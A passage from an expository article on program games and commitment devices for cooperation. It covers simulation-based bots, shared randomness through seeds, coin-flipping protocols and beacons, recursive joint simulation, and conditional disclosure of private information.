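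Code-comparing programs can also handle the pirates without any random numbers. They can all cooperate if their texts match and hire lawyers if one text differs. The obstacle is therefore the combination of simulation and private randomness, not either one alone. Tennenholtz's folk theorem holds for the uncorrelated game, but simulationist programs can't achieve every outcome it covers.

### Choosing different time steps for different players

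Principals can choose how often their programs look far back, and their choices can differ. In the second trust game, one program never simulates and the other always does. Cooper and colleagues use a larger example, with a government and 99 citizens, to show that the bots' usual distribution of time steps, which has a fixed probability of stopping at each level, can be too restrictive.

The government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and each citizen pays or evades taxes. A dictatorial government gains 1 unless all the citizens evade, in which case it loses 100. A democratic government loses 10 if some but not all citizens evade. A citizen gains 1 by evading in a democracy. In a dictatorship, a citizen loses 0.1 by paying and 10 by evading.

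The parties would like democracy with everyone paying. The government's program must be more likely than the citizens' programs to reach very late time steps, so that it deters citizens from evading only at those steps. But all 99 citizens have to detect a deviation by the government at once to deter it, so their programs must usually look further back than the government's. These two requirements contradict each other if every program has a fixed probability of stopping at each level.

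Other distributions avoid the contradiction. Cooper and colleagues put the government at time step 0 in 80% of plays and each citizen at time step 1 in 99% of plays, with a long tail of later steps for both. The citizens then usually look one step further back than the government, but the government is more likely to reach very late steps. With these distributions, no late deviation of the kind used in the proof is profitable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the agreement, but someone would still have to write programs that uphold it.

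### The open question for two players

The impossibility proof for the pirates needs a third player, since each of the first two gets away with defecting unless two others respond together. Cooper and colleagues find that their theorem is much less restrictive with two players. It doesn't rule out any agreement that meets these conditions:

- Both players get strictly more than their minimax payoffs.
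- Every other pair of strategies makes at least one player worse off.
- At least one player is also worse off on balance when the effects of the two players' changes are added up separately, each with the other player keeping to the agreement.

The chain of detection from the pirate example shows why. Suppose player 1 deviates with probability $p$, and player 2 has to detect this with probability at least $f(p)$ to deter it. Player 2 can then deviate at those same late time steps, so player 1 has to detect that with some probability $g(f(p))$. For the pirates, a requirement of 3/4 led to another of at least 3/4, and the requirements never weakened. Under the conditions for two players, $g(f(p))$ is always less than $p$. Each requirement is therefore weaker than the one two steps before, so the players can choose distributions of time steps that satisfy all of them.

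It is not known whether simulationist programs can reach every such agreement. The theorem covers only one kind of deviation, and a program that withstands it may still fail against another. In February 2026 Oesterheld told Filan that the paper's concrete questions were still open. He thought the two-player case was one of them but wasn't entirely sure. No later paper seems to have settled the question.

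Duclaux and colleagues study programs that act on information about each other, which may be less than the full code. For two players, they show that if both can change what their programs do without the other program detecting it, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the Nash equilibria of the original game that use no randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Simulation with private randomness falls between this complete failure of detection and full detection, because a late deviation escapes notice only some of the time.

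### Paying to learn another player's probabilities

Often only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study two players, Alice and Bob. Bob submits a robot to act for him, and Alice can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to simulate it before she acts. If she does, she learns the exact probabilities of the robot's actions but not which action it will take this time, because she can't predict its source of randomness. She then does whatever is best for her given those probabilities. Bob can also choose at random among several robots, and Alice learns which one he chose if she simulates it.

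In their main example, Bob asks Alice to lend him 100,000 dollars, with which he can make a profit of 40,000. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When partial trust is not an option and Alice cannot simulate Bob's robot, she walks out, because Bob would do better with a robot that steals the money. If she could predict the robot's actual move, there would be an equilibrium that is better for both, in which Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob sometimes submits a robot that cooperates and sometimes one that defects.

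If she learns only the probabilities, this equilibrium disappears. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still trust it after simulating. He can lower the rate to 5/6, where trusting is worth exactly 0 to her. The simulation cost doesn't affect her choice to trust, because she has already incurred it by then. But since she expects to gain nothing from trusting, she won't simulate in the first place, and the players do what they would do if simulation were unavailable.

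The trustor who samples twice in the second trust game avoids this problem because player 1's principal submits the program in advance. That program refuses to send the money if it finds any greed, even when sending would be profitable on average. Alice can't commit in this way because she chooses after seeing the probabilities, so she accepts even a robot that is barely worth trusting.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if Bob's robot sees Alice's action before it chooses its own. They assume here that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. The robot can then give Alice a low payoff after every action except the one Bob wants, and a payoff just high enough after that one to make her choose it. She gets no more than she could guarantee herself anyway, so she has no reason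 to pay for simulation.

Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust partially and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. Bob then has a reason to stop lowering the cooperation rate at 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that, Alice would switch from full to partial trust after simulating, and Bob would lose more than he gained by lowering the rate.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. Alice either trusts partially without simulating, or simulates and then trusts fully or walks out. If simulation costs 2, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time, Alice simulates about 31% of the time, and their average payoffs are about 3.4 and 17.2. Without simulation, both would get 0. The occasional defecting robot makes simulation worthwhile for Alice, and Bob needs it less often as the cost of simulation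 falls.

Kovařík and colleagues find a similar benefit when the players need both trust and coordination. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different projects but must choose the same one before Alice decides whether to trust Bob. If a betrayal would hurt Alice badly enough, and Bob loses enough when she walks out of a project they have both chosen, neither takes part without simulation. If Alice can simulate Bob's robot, the robot can usually choose her favourite project and sometimes his. Alice then has a reason to simulate, because she wants to know which project to choose.

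These results cover particular types of game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for all games.

Randomness that others can't predict can also be an advantage. In another of their examples, Bob has to put his profits in a password-protected account after cooperating with Alice. If she could predict his robot's actual choices, she would know the password and could take the money, so Bob wouldn't cooperate. If she learns only the probabilities of those choices, a random password keeps the money safe. In a conversation with Filan, Oesterheld discusses the same problem for programs that share a random sequence. Everyone would know a password chosen from the shared numbers, so the players would have to agree to punish anyone who uses it.

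## Producing a random signal that no player controls

Correlated bots must all use the same sequence of random numbers. If Row supplied the sequence in the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, Row could always start it with a number below 1/2, and Column would always be the lone cooperator. The players can avoid needing a neutral supplier by generating the numbers together in a way that neither can influence.

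### The jointly controlled lottery

Row and Column each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. They then add the two numbers modulo 2, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 2, so 1 + 1 gives 0. The results are:

| | Column chooses 0 | Column chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Row chooses 1** | 1 | 0 |

If Row chooses 0 with probability $p$ and Column chooses 0 with probability $q$, the result is 0 with probability

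$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

When $q = 1/2$, this equals 1/2 for every $p$. A player who chooses at random therefore makes the coin fair, and the other player can't bias it. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

Both players choosing at random is an equilibrium. Row would lose nothing by always choosing 0 while Column keeps choosing at random, but Column might notice and exploit the bias. For example, if Row chose 0 in 60% of plays, Column could make the result 1 in 60% of plays by always choosing 1.

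Kalai and colleagues describe a contract for two people who both want something they can't divide, such as custody of a child. The one who gets it has a payoff of 3 and the other has 2, but both get 0 if they both insist or both yield. Each submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first player gets custody if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average payoff of 2.5 by choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability.

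For other odds, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. If Row picks 0.62 and Column picks 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33. With any number of players, the result is uniform if at least one of them picks uniformly and independently of the others. Adding the other numbers shifts all of that player's possible picks by the same amount, wrapping from 1 back to 0, so they stay evenly spread.

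### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues use this lottery to prove a folk theorem about conditional commitments. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, which selects the player's action based on the other player's device. A program that reads the other program's code is one example. The devices respond to each other rather than to actions, because commitments that respond to actions can contradict each other. If one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

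The theorem is that every finite two-player game has a single collection of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, all payoffs that are individually rational and feasible with correlation. Commitment is voluntary, so each player can instead take an action directly, and the other player's device can't respond to the choice of action.

A device in the proof has three parts:

- $x_i$, the agreement that player *i* proposes, written as a probability for each outcome
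- $r_i$, a number between 0 and 1
- $s_i$, a fallback action

If the two proposals match, the fractional part of $r_1 + r_2$ selects the outcome with the agreed probabilities, just as a shared random number would. Otherwise, each player plays their fallback action. In equilibrium, both players propose the same agreement, choose $r_i$ uniformly, and draw $s_i$ from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to the minimax payoff.

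In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, both players could propose that Row alone defects half the time and Column alone defects the other half, with defection as the fallback. If they pick 0.62 and 0.71, the fractional part of the sum is 0.33, which makes Row the defector. Row can't improve the odds by picking $r_1$ differently. If Row proposes another agreement, Column falls back on defection and Row gets at most 1.

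The lottery is necessary because the devices never randomise. Once the players have chosen their devices, both actions are fixed, and in fight-or-relinquish no single pair of actions gives both players more than their minimax payoff. The randomness therefore has to come from the players' choice of devices. The outcome depends on the sum, so neither player gains by picking one number over another. If it depended on $r_1$ alone, player 1 would pick the number that gave them the highest payoff.

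This is also why the theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. He considers only equilibria in which each principal submits a single program, so the programs share no random numbers.

The fallback action also needs protection when the punishment is random, because a device that could read its opponent's fallback action could prepare the best response to it. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from their collection. Programs that read all of each other's code have no such protection, which is another reason to use private numbers for random punishments.

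The proof uses numbers with infinitely many digits, but if every probability in the agreement is a multiple of $1/n$, each player only has to pick one of $n$ numbers. A finite collection of devices can therefore get as close as the players like to any target. It can cover all the payoffs exactly only in special cases. If the game's payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, exact coverage is possible only if the individually rational and feasible payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the game above they form a triangle, so no finite collection covers them all.

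### Seeds in the code

Cooper and colleagues suggest a similar method for programs. Each principal draws a random string of $k$ bits, called a seed, and writes it into the program. The programs combine all the seeds with XOR, which adds the bits in each position modulo 2, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Each program then feeds the combined seed into the same pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. All programs therefore get the same sequence. If the other principals draw their seeds uniformly, a principal can't change the distribution of the combined seed by choosing a different seed of its own.

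Programs with different seeds have different texts, so a code-comparing program has to leave the seeds out of the comparison. It should also accept only a literal bit string as a seed. If Column could write "the opposite of Row's seed" instead, the combined seed would always be all ones.

If programs simulate one another, the seeds should also be kept out of their code. A simulated program receives the others' code along with its shortened sequence. If that code contains the original seeds, the program can calculate the full sequence and detect that its own input is missing the first few numbers. The principals can instead submit their seeds in separate files. Whoever runs the programs then combines the seeds and gives the programs only the resulting sequence, and the principals can check the calculation afterwards.

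### Seeing the other seed first

If one principal can read the other's seed before choosing their own, they control the result. If Row's seed is 1011 and Column wants a combined seed of 0001, Column submits 1010. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, Column can make Row the lone cooperator every time and get 10, while Row gets 0. Row's program can't detect this, because Column's program follows the agreement in every other respect.

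A player benefits from even one chance to revise its seed. Suppose Column draws a seed at random, sees Row's seed, and has time to try only one alternative. Each of Column's two seeds is favourable half the time, so at least one is favourable in 3/4 of plays. Column then averages 7.5 and Row 2.5.

### The last time step

A finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a maximum time step. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program could safely defect at this step if it could detect that it was there. Programs simulate others only at time steps earlier than their own, so no program can be simulating one at the maximum step.

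Suppose the seed yields 100 random numbers, followed by one more below ε = 0.1 to make sure that the simulations end. Each program receives the sequence only up to the first number below ε, because it could otherwise count the remaining numbers and recognise a simulation by the missing ones. The programs reach time step 100 if none of the 100 numbers is below 0.1, which has probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003,$$

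or about 1 in 38,000.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, this kind of opportunity is enough to destroy cooperation in theory. Both players defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Likewise, if both programs defect at time step 100 whatever they observe, defecting at time step 99 has no consequences, because only programs at time step 100 simulate it. Programs that respond only to simulated histories therefore can't cooperate in an exact equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

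But a program can gain very little by defecting. Suppose both programs in Howard's game cooperate until they observe a defection and then defect. A program that defects only at time step 100 gains an extra 1 in 0.003% of plays, which raises its average from 2 to about 2.00003. Defecting earlier lowers its average. A program that starts at time step 99 gains 1 with probability 0.000003 but loses 1 with probability 0.00003, because the other program punishes it at time step 100. The agreement is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which no principal can gain more than 0.00003 by deviating.

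Cooperation would unravel only if one principal considered this gain worth a special case in the code, the other expected that and defected one step earlier, and the two continued in this way for a hundred steps. If writing or checking the extra code took even a little effort, the process would stop at the start.

Longer seeds reduce the danger further, with the possible gain shrinking towards zero as $k$ grows. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding the last time step would take too much computation, since a principal would have to calculate every possible sequence. A combined seed of 128 bits allows about $3 \times 10^{38}$ of them. If the generator behaves like a truly random one and ε is 0.1, the longest would last roughly 840 time steps. Cooper and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

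### Sealing the seeds

Principals who can't submit at the same moment can use a cryptographic commitment. Each principal publishes an encoded version of its seed, which hides the seed but prevents the principal from changing it later. Once both encoded versions are public, the principals reveal their seeds. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell in practice which it is, but the player can prove it later by publishing the factors.

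*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) gives a complete procedure for a single coin flip between Alice and Bob, who have just divorced and want to decide by telephone who gets the car. The procedure uses the Jacobi symbol, which assigns +1 or −1 to a number $x$ that has no factor in common with $n$. Anyone who knows $x$ and $n$ can calculate the symbol quickly.

1. Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product $n$.
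2. Alice picks a random number $x$ and sends Bob the remainder of $x^2$ when divided by $n$.
3. Bob guesses whether the symbol of $x$ is +1 or −1.
4. Alice reveals $x$. Bob checks that its square leaves the right remainder, and he wins if his guess was correct.

Suppose $n$ is 21 and Alice picks 2, so she sends 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob can only guess. If Alice could find both 2 and 5, she could reveal whichever made her win. But their difference, 3, is a factor of 21. In general, a pair of numbers that lets Alice cheat also gives her the factors of $n$, which she can't find if the primes are large enough. Blum suggested primes of 80 digits. Computers can now factor the product of two such primes, so a modern version would need larger ones.

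Alice learns the result before Bob does, so she could hang up if she has lost. To prevent this, Blum proposes that both sign their messages and that a judge be able to force either of them to finish. The judge's rules are mechanical enough that Blum suggests thinking of the judge as a computer.

### Players who quit

Without a judge, a principal can refuse to open a sealed seed. Suppose the programs treat a refusal as a deviation and both defect. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, Row opens first, so Column knows the result before deciding whether to open. Column opens if the toss makes it the lone defector, which gets it 10, and refuses if the toss makes it the lone cooperator, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Column averages 5.5 and Row only 0.5. Mutual defection, the usual punishment, doesn't deter Column from refusing because losing the toss is even worse. Repeating the toss after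 a refusal would not help, since Column could keep refusing until the result was favourable.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that two players can't avoid the problem completely by exchanging more messages if a player must still end up with a result when the other quits. At each stage, both players have a default result that they will use if the other quits. These defaults are independent before the players exchange any messages and must agree at the end, so some message must bring one player's default closer to the other's.

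A player can exploit this by following the rules up to that point and looking at their own default. If it is the result they want, they send one more message and quit. Otherwise they quit immediately. Cleve lists $4r + 1$ simple attacks for a protocol with $r$ rounds and shows that their average effect can't be zero.

Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, give the resulting limit. In any two-player protocol with $r$ rounds, some attack changes the probability of heads by at least

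$$\frac{1}{8r+2}.$$

For 100 rounds, this is about 0.12 percentage points. Cryptography can't remove it, because the attacker only has to decide when to stop.

A simple way to reduce the bias is to flip many coins with Blum's method and take the majority. Quitting affects only one flip, which rarely decides the majority, so the bias falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$. Moran and colleagues achieve a bias of at most $1/(4r - c)$, where $c$ is a constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their protocol hides the round in which the real result first appears. A player who quits before that round has learned nothing about the result, and quitting after it has almost no effect.

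Cleve's limit also covers attacks that hurt the attacker, which a self-interested principal wouldn't use. The programs can therefore include a rule that whoever withholds a seed loses the toss. If Column refuses to open its seed, Row's program defects and Column's cooperates, so Column gets 0, the same as if it had opened a losing seed. Column can't switch to defecting, because the principals have already submitted their programs. If Column's program had lacked this rule, Row's program could have detected the deviation from the start by reading its code.

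With more players, someone can quit to help a friend. Suppose three players draw for a prize, and anyone who withholds a seed drops out while the others draw again. Players 2 and 3 together have a 2/3 chance of winning. If player 3 opens last and drops out whenever player 1 is about to win, player 2 gets another chance, and the pair wins with probability

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

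According to Moran and colleagues, a completely fair toss is possible if most players are honest and everyone can broadcast messages to all the others. If at least half may cheat, Beimel, Omri and Orlov explain in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Cleve's result again implies that the cheaters can bias an $r$-round protocol by an amount of order $1/r$. Wu, Asharov and Shi show that a toss can sometimes prevent a coalition of more than half the players from profiting by cheating, if at least two players remain outside it, and they determine exactly when this is possible.

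Earlier work of this kind assumed that each player wants one particular result and has no preference among the others. When an agreement has several possible outcomes, though, players usually rank them. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) studies this more general case.

### Public randomness beacons

The principals can avoid exchanging seeds by using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at regular times. They agree to use a future number, such as the first one after noon on Friday, and submit their programs before then. Nobody can withhold a contribution, but the players have to trust the beacon.

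The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its beacon to publish 512 random bits every minute. Each release has a digital signature and a link to earlier releases, which makes it hard to change the record later without anyone noticing. The players still have to trust that NIST generated the bits randomly, rather than choosing them to favour someone, and did not reveal them early.

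The drand network divides this trust among several organisations, each holding a share of a secret key. In every round, they sign the round number with their shares. Once enough of them have signed, anyone can combine their signatures into a single group signature, check it, and derive the random number from it. Each round has only one valid group signature, so the organisations can't choose the result. But if enough of them colluded, they could calculate future numbers, and if too many went offline, the network would stop producing numbers.

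A player who can't change the number still benefits from knowing it in advance. If Column knows the number before submission, Column can defect instead of being the lone cooperator, and again averages 5.5.

The principals can protect themselves by adding their own seeds to the beacon's number. If the beacon's operators can foresee the number but not change it, Column can control the result only if it knows both the number and Row's seed before submission. Adding seeds doesn't help against an operator who can choose the number after reading them.

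Whoever runs the programs should fetch the beacon's number once, expand it into a sequence and supply that as input. If the programs fetched the number themselves, a simulated program could compare it with the shortened sequence it received and detect that it is being simulated. The beacon's number is also finite, so the sequence still has a last time step.

It also matters who can see the signal. Brice and colleagues argue that it is rarely realistic for every player to have access to shared randomness, and mention committees and voting systems in which only certain groups observe a given signal. Limited access is a problem when all programs must carry out an agreement together, but punishers sometimes need a signal hidden from the player they punish, which they can produce by exchanging seeds privately.

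| Source | What the players have to trust | Timing | Who can see the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeds submitted with the programs** | At least one principal draws a seed at random, and nobody sees it early | All principals submit at the same time | All programs |
| **Sealed seeds** | The cryptography, and a judge or forfeit rule that deters withholding | Principals open the seeds after submitting their programs | Everyone who sees the opened seeds |
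| **Seeds exchanged privately** | At least one member draws at random, and no member leaks the result | The group exchanges seeds before the programs run | Only the programs of that group |
| **NIST's beacon** | NIST neither chooses the numbers to favour anyone nor reveals them early | Principals submit before the release | The public |
| **drand** | Too few operators collude to foresee the numbers, and enough stay online | Principals submit before the named round | The public |

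## Using a common signal in commitments, contracts and institutions

Bylaws, treaties and published promises can also state in advance how one party will respond to another. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model transparent institutions and people whose commitments depend on each other's. The comparison works best when the other parties can read the rules, the rules determine what happens, and nobody can change them later. Many human arrangements lack at least one of these features, but a third party can sometimes supply it.

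### Institutions that can read each other's rules

Critch and colleagues treat source code as a formal model of an institution's operating procedures. One company can read another's bylaws, much as one program reads another's code. Their two proof-based programs represent two kinds of policy. A strict institution, like FairBot, cooperates only if it has confirmed that its counterpart will cooperate, while a lenient one cooperates unless it has confirmed that its counterpart will defect.

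The lenient policy never takes advantage of a cooperator. But as with the programs, two lenient institutions defect if they understand each other well enough, while two strict ones cooperate. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, no useful proof fits, so two lenient programs both cooperate. Two lenient institutions might therefore cooperate until they reveal their inner workings to each other. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to do so to consider adopting the strict policy first.

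For strict institutions, they draft a "cooperative affidavit". Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed document with this argument:

1. The document and the findings amount to a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both can read the document, so they know that the other institution will cooperate.
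3. Each institution's policies make it cooperate once it knows this.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit only triggers policies that both institutions already have. It isn't a contract and contains no penalties. The argument is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some arguments of this kind are valid. The known proof relies on the sentence Ψ, which is hard to relate to anything an institution does. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a proof could refer directly to itself, as the affidavit does.

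The analogy has other limits. The theorem applies to reasoners that can represent numbers, computable functions and their own chains of reasoning, including the resources needed to produce each chain. A committee does this loosely at best. Its staff and culture can also change after an inspection, whereas a submitted program stays the same. Critch and colleagues mention currency crises as possible self-fulfilling prophecies, but they also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that avoidable crises are very difficult to distinguish from inevitable ones. The model might apply to such cases, but they don't test it.

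Institutions may also be reliable only some of the time. If two programs each cooperate with probability $q$, both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, however their random choices are related. For $q = 0.6$, this minimum is only 20%, and it occurs when the two programs never defect at the same time. Institutions that have to act together can avoid such a low rate by tying their decisions to the same signal, as programs can.

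### Watching a joint simulation

With a third party's help, the players don't need to read each other's rules. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes a device that simulates the players' interaction and shows all of them the result before they act. The players are AI agents, a term used loosely for any decision-making system that runs on a computer.

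A single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have just watched one know that they are in the real game and that their actions can't influence anyone else's, so they defect. The device therefore also shows the simulated players a simulation, and so on. To keep this from continuing forever, it starts each further simulation only with some probability $p$, such as 99%:

```
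to play one level:
    with probability p, play the level below and keep its record
    otherwise, start with an empty record
    show the record to all players, and let each choose an action
    add these actions to the record
```

Only the actions at the top level affect the payoffs. Players can see how many levels are below them, but not whether there are any above.

The players at the deepest level act first, so that level corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real play corresponds to the last. Exactly $k$ simulated rounds come before the real one with probability $p^k(1-p)$. These probabilities are also the weights of the rounds in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts $p$ times as much as the one before, so any strategies give the same average payoffs in both games. Any number of players can therefore reach any payoffs that are feasible with correlation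 and strictly individually rational, if $p$ is close enough to 1.

Suppose the players in Howard's game cooperate until the record shows a defection, and then defect. Whatever record a player sees, the probability of being in the real play is $1-p$. A player who defects gets 3 if the play is real. Otherwise the players above see the defection and defect, which leaves the defector with 1. The average is

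$$3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p,$$

which is no more than 2 if $p$ is at least 1/2. For $p = 0.99$, it is 1.02.

The device can also serve as a coin flip. In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, the players could agree that Row alone defects if the number of levels below is even and Column alone defects if it is odd. For $p = 0.99$, the number is even in about 50.3% of plays, so Row averages 5.03 and Column 4.97. The device solves the three pirates' problem too, because all the pirates watch the same simulation and therefore detect a defection together, even if the defector used private random numbers.

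Players can also use the device for unfair agreements. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one player has to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of levels below is divisible by 10. In Howard's game with $p = 0.99$, the first player averages about 1.79 and the other 2.10. Each player has to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, so the players would probably use the device only if all of them expected to gain. The unfair agreement meets this condition, since 1.79 is more than the 1 from mutual defection.

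The probability of another simulation may also vary with depth, for instance because a person has to start each one and eventually loses patience. The equivalence still holds with different weights, as long as the simulations are certain to end. A fixed maximum, however, undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device can run at most three simulations, each with probability 0.8, the four possible rounds have weights of 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 51.2%. Players who see three levels below them know that they are in the real play, so they defect, which leads players with fewer levels below them to defect as well.

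The approach assumes that players can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, and that simulated players care only about what happens in the real one. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer defend the first assumption against the objection that a conscious agent could always tell that it was real. They argue that an AI agent perceives its environment only as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly.

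Whether this works in practice depends on the task. In one example, Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in the simulations below it and outputs an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, the programs cannot detect which run is real. But if the programs had to send the money from online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

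Unlike programs in a program game, programs that use Cecile's device see only each other's behaviour, so the players don't have to show each other their code. Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated bots as a decentralised version of the device. Principals who use the bots have to trust the shared sequence and whoever runs the programs, while Alice and Bob also rely on Cecile to run the simulations and keep their code private. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation together, so that nobody learns anything if one of them departs from the procedure.

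### Disclosing information only to those who disclose

So far, all the players have known one another's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players with private information, which game theorists call a player's type. In its example, two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and they fight if country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

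Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each country 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If country 1 believes that country 2 is strong with probability 1/5, its best offer is 0.2, which a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one rejects. But if inspectors confirmed that country 2 was strong, the countries could agree on 0.8 for country 2 and 0.2 for country 1. Each would get 0.1 more than from fighting.

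But inspectors would also find country 2's weak point, which is in one of two places. Country 1 wouldn't risk a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight. Country 2 could safely admit inspectors if country 1 had committed itself not to use what they found.

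DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a commitment device that reads the other players' devices. The device uses a common random signal to choose an action, and it also decides which other players will learn its own player's type. If all the devices match the agreement, the players disclose their types to one another and take the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose their types only among themselves and punish that player.

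Their folk theorem says that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are interim individually rational and feasible when players can correlate their actions. A payoff is interim individually rational if each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they could get when punished. The punishers may correlate their random choices, but the theorem assumes that the punished player's action is independent of those choices. If that player's device can read the signal the punishers share, the punishment may be weaker, as in the earlier game where player 3 could see the punishers' coin.

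*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) proves a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but can't verify their types. The theorem also requires incentive compatibility, which means that no player can gain by claiming to be another type. An agreement that gives country 2 a share of 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak fails this condition, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need the condition because players in their model can refuse to disclose their type but can't disclose a false one. This makes a large difference in some bargaining problems, where no incentive-compatible agreement is efficient. An agreement is efficient if no change to it would make one player better off without making another worse off.

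The devices in both theorems recognise only exact counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also write a program that runs the others, extending the epsilon-grounded bot. It chooses an action as follows:

1. It runs the other programs to find out whether they disclose their types. If any of them doesn't, it punishes.
2. If they all disclose, it takes the agreed action with probability ε without checking further.
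3. Otherwise, it runs the other programs again to find out what actions they choose. It takes the agreed action if they all do, and punishes if they don't.

The program also discloses its player's type to everyone with probability ε. Otherwise, it checks whether the other programs disclose their types and take the agreed actions. If they do, it discloses to all of them. If any of them deviates, it can still disclose to the other punishers, who may need the information to choose the right punishment.

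Each check can start several more, so the programs stop together by using the shared device that tracks their depth. The device draws one number per level, and every run reads the numbers for its own level and the next. If the next level's number is below ε, a program that is choosing an action runs shortened versions of the others' disclosure checks, which end as soon as they try to run another program. Once the numbers at two successive levels are below ε, no further runs start. The device never reveals the level, so a program can't determine whether it is at the top.

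The programs form only an approximate equilibrium. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most

$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

by deviating. For ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of $u$. The program also occasionally punishes another that would have cooperated, because it ends the other program's check too early.

Sharing code can reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping a player's strategy code separate from its private data. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or able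 to commit firmly enough, for the full scheme.

### Finding the best commitment

Even when commitments are binding, finding the best one can take too much computation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader, such as a government or an employer, who publicly commits to an action or a mixture of actions and can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. The other players, called followers, then choose their actions.

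"Best commitment" here means the one that is best for the leader. In Howard's game, Row, as leader, does best by committing to defect and to pay Column an amount of 1 if it cooperates. Column then gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour, so Column cooperates and Row gets 2.

With several followers, the leader also has to consider how they respond to one another. Even if they always play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, and this holds with just two followers and a leader who has only one action. The followers randomise independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of unknown numbers, which makes the search difficult.

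A correlation device removes this difficulty. The leader commits to a probability $D(a)$ for each outcome $a$ and then acts as a mediator, making private recommendations. Let $t_j(a_j)$ be the leader's payment to follower *j* for obeying the recommendation $a_j$, multiplied by the probability of that recommendation. The leader then maximises

$$\sum_a D(a)\,u_1(a) - \sum_{j,\,a_j} t_j(a_j),$$

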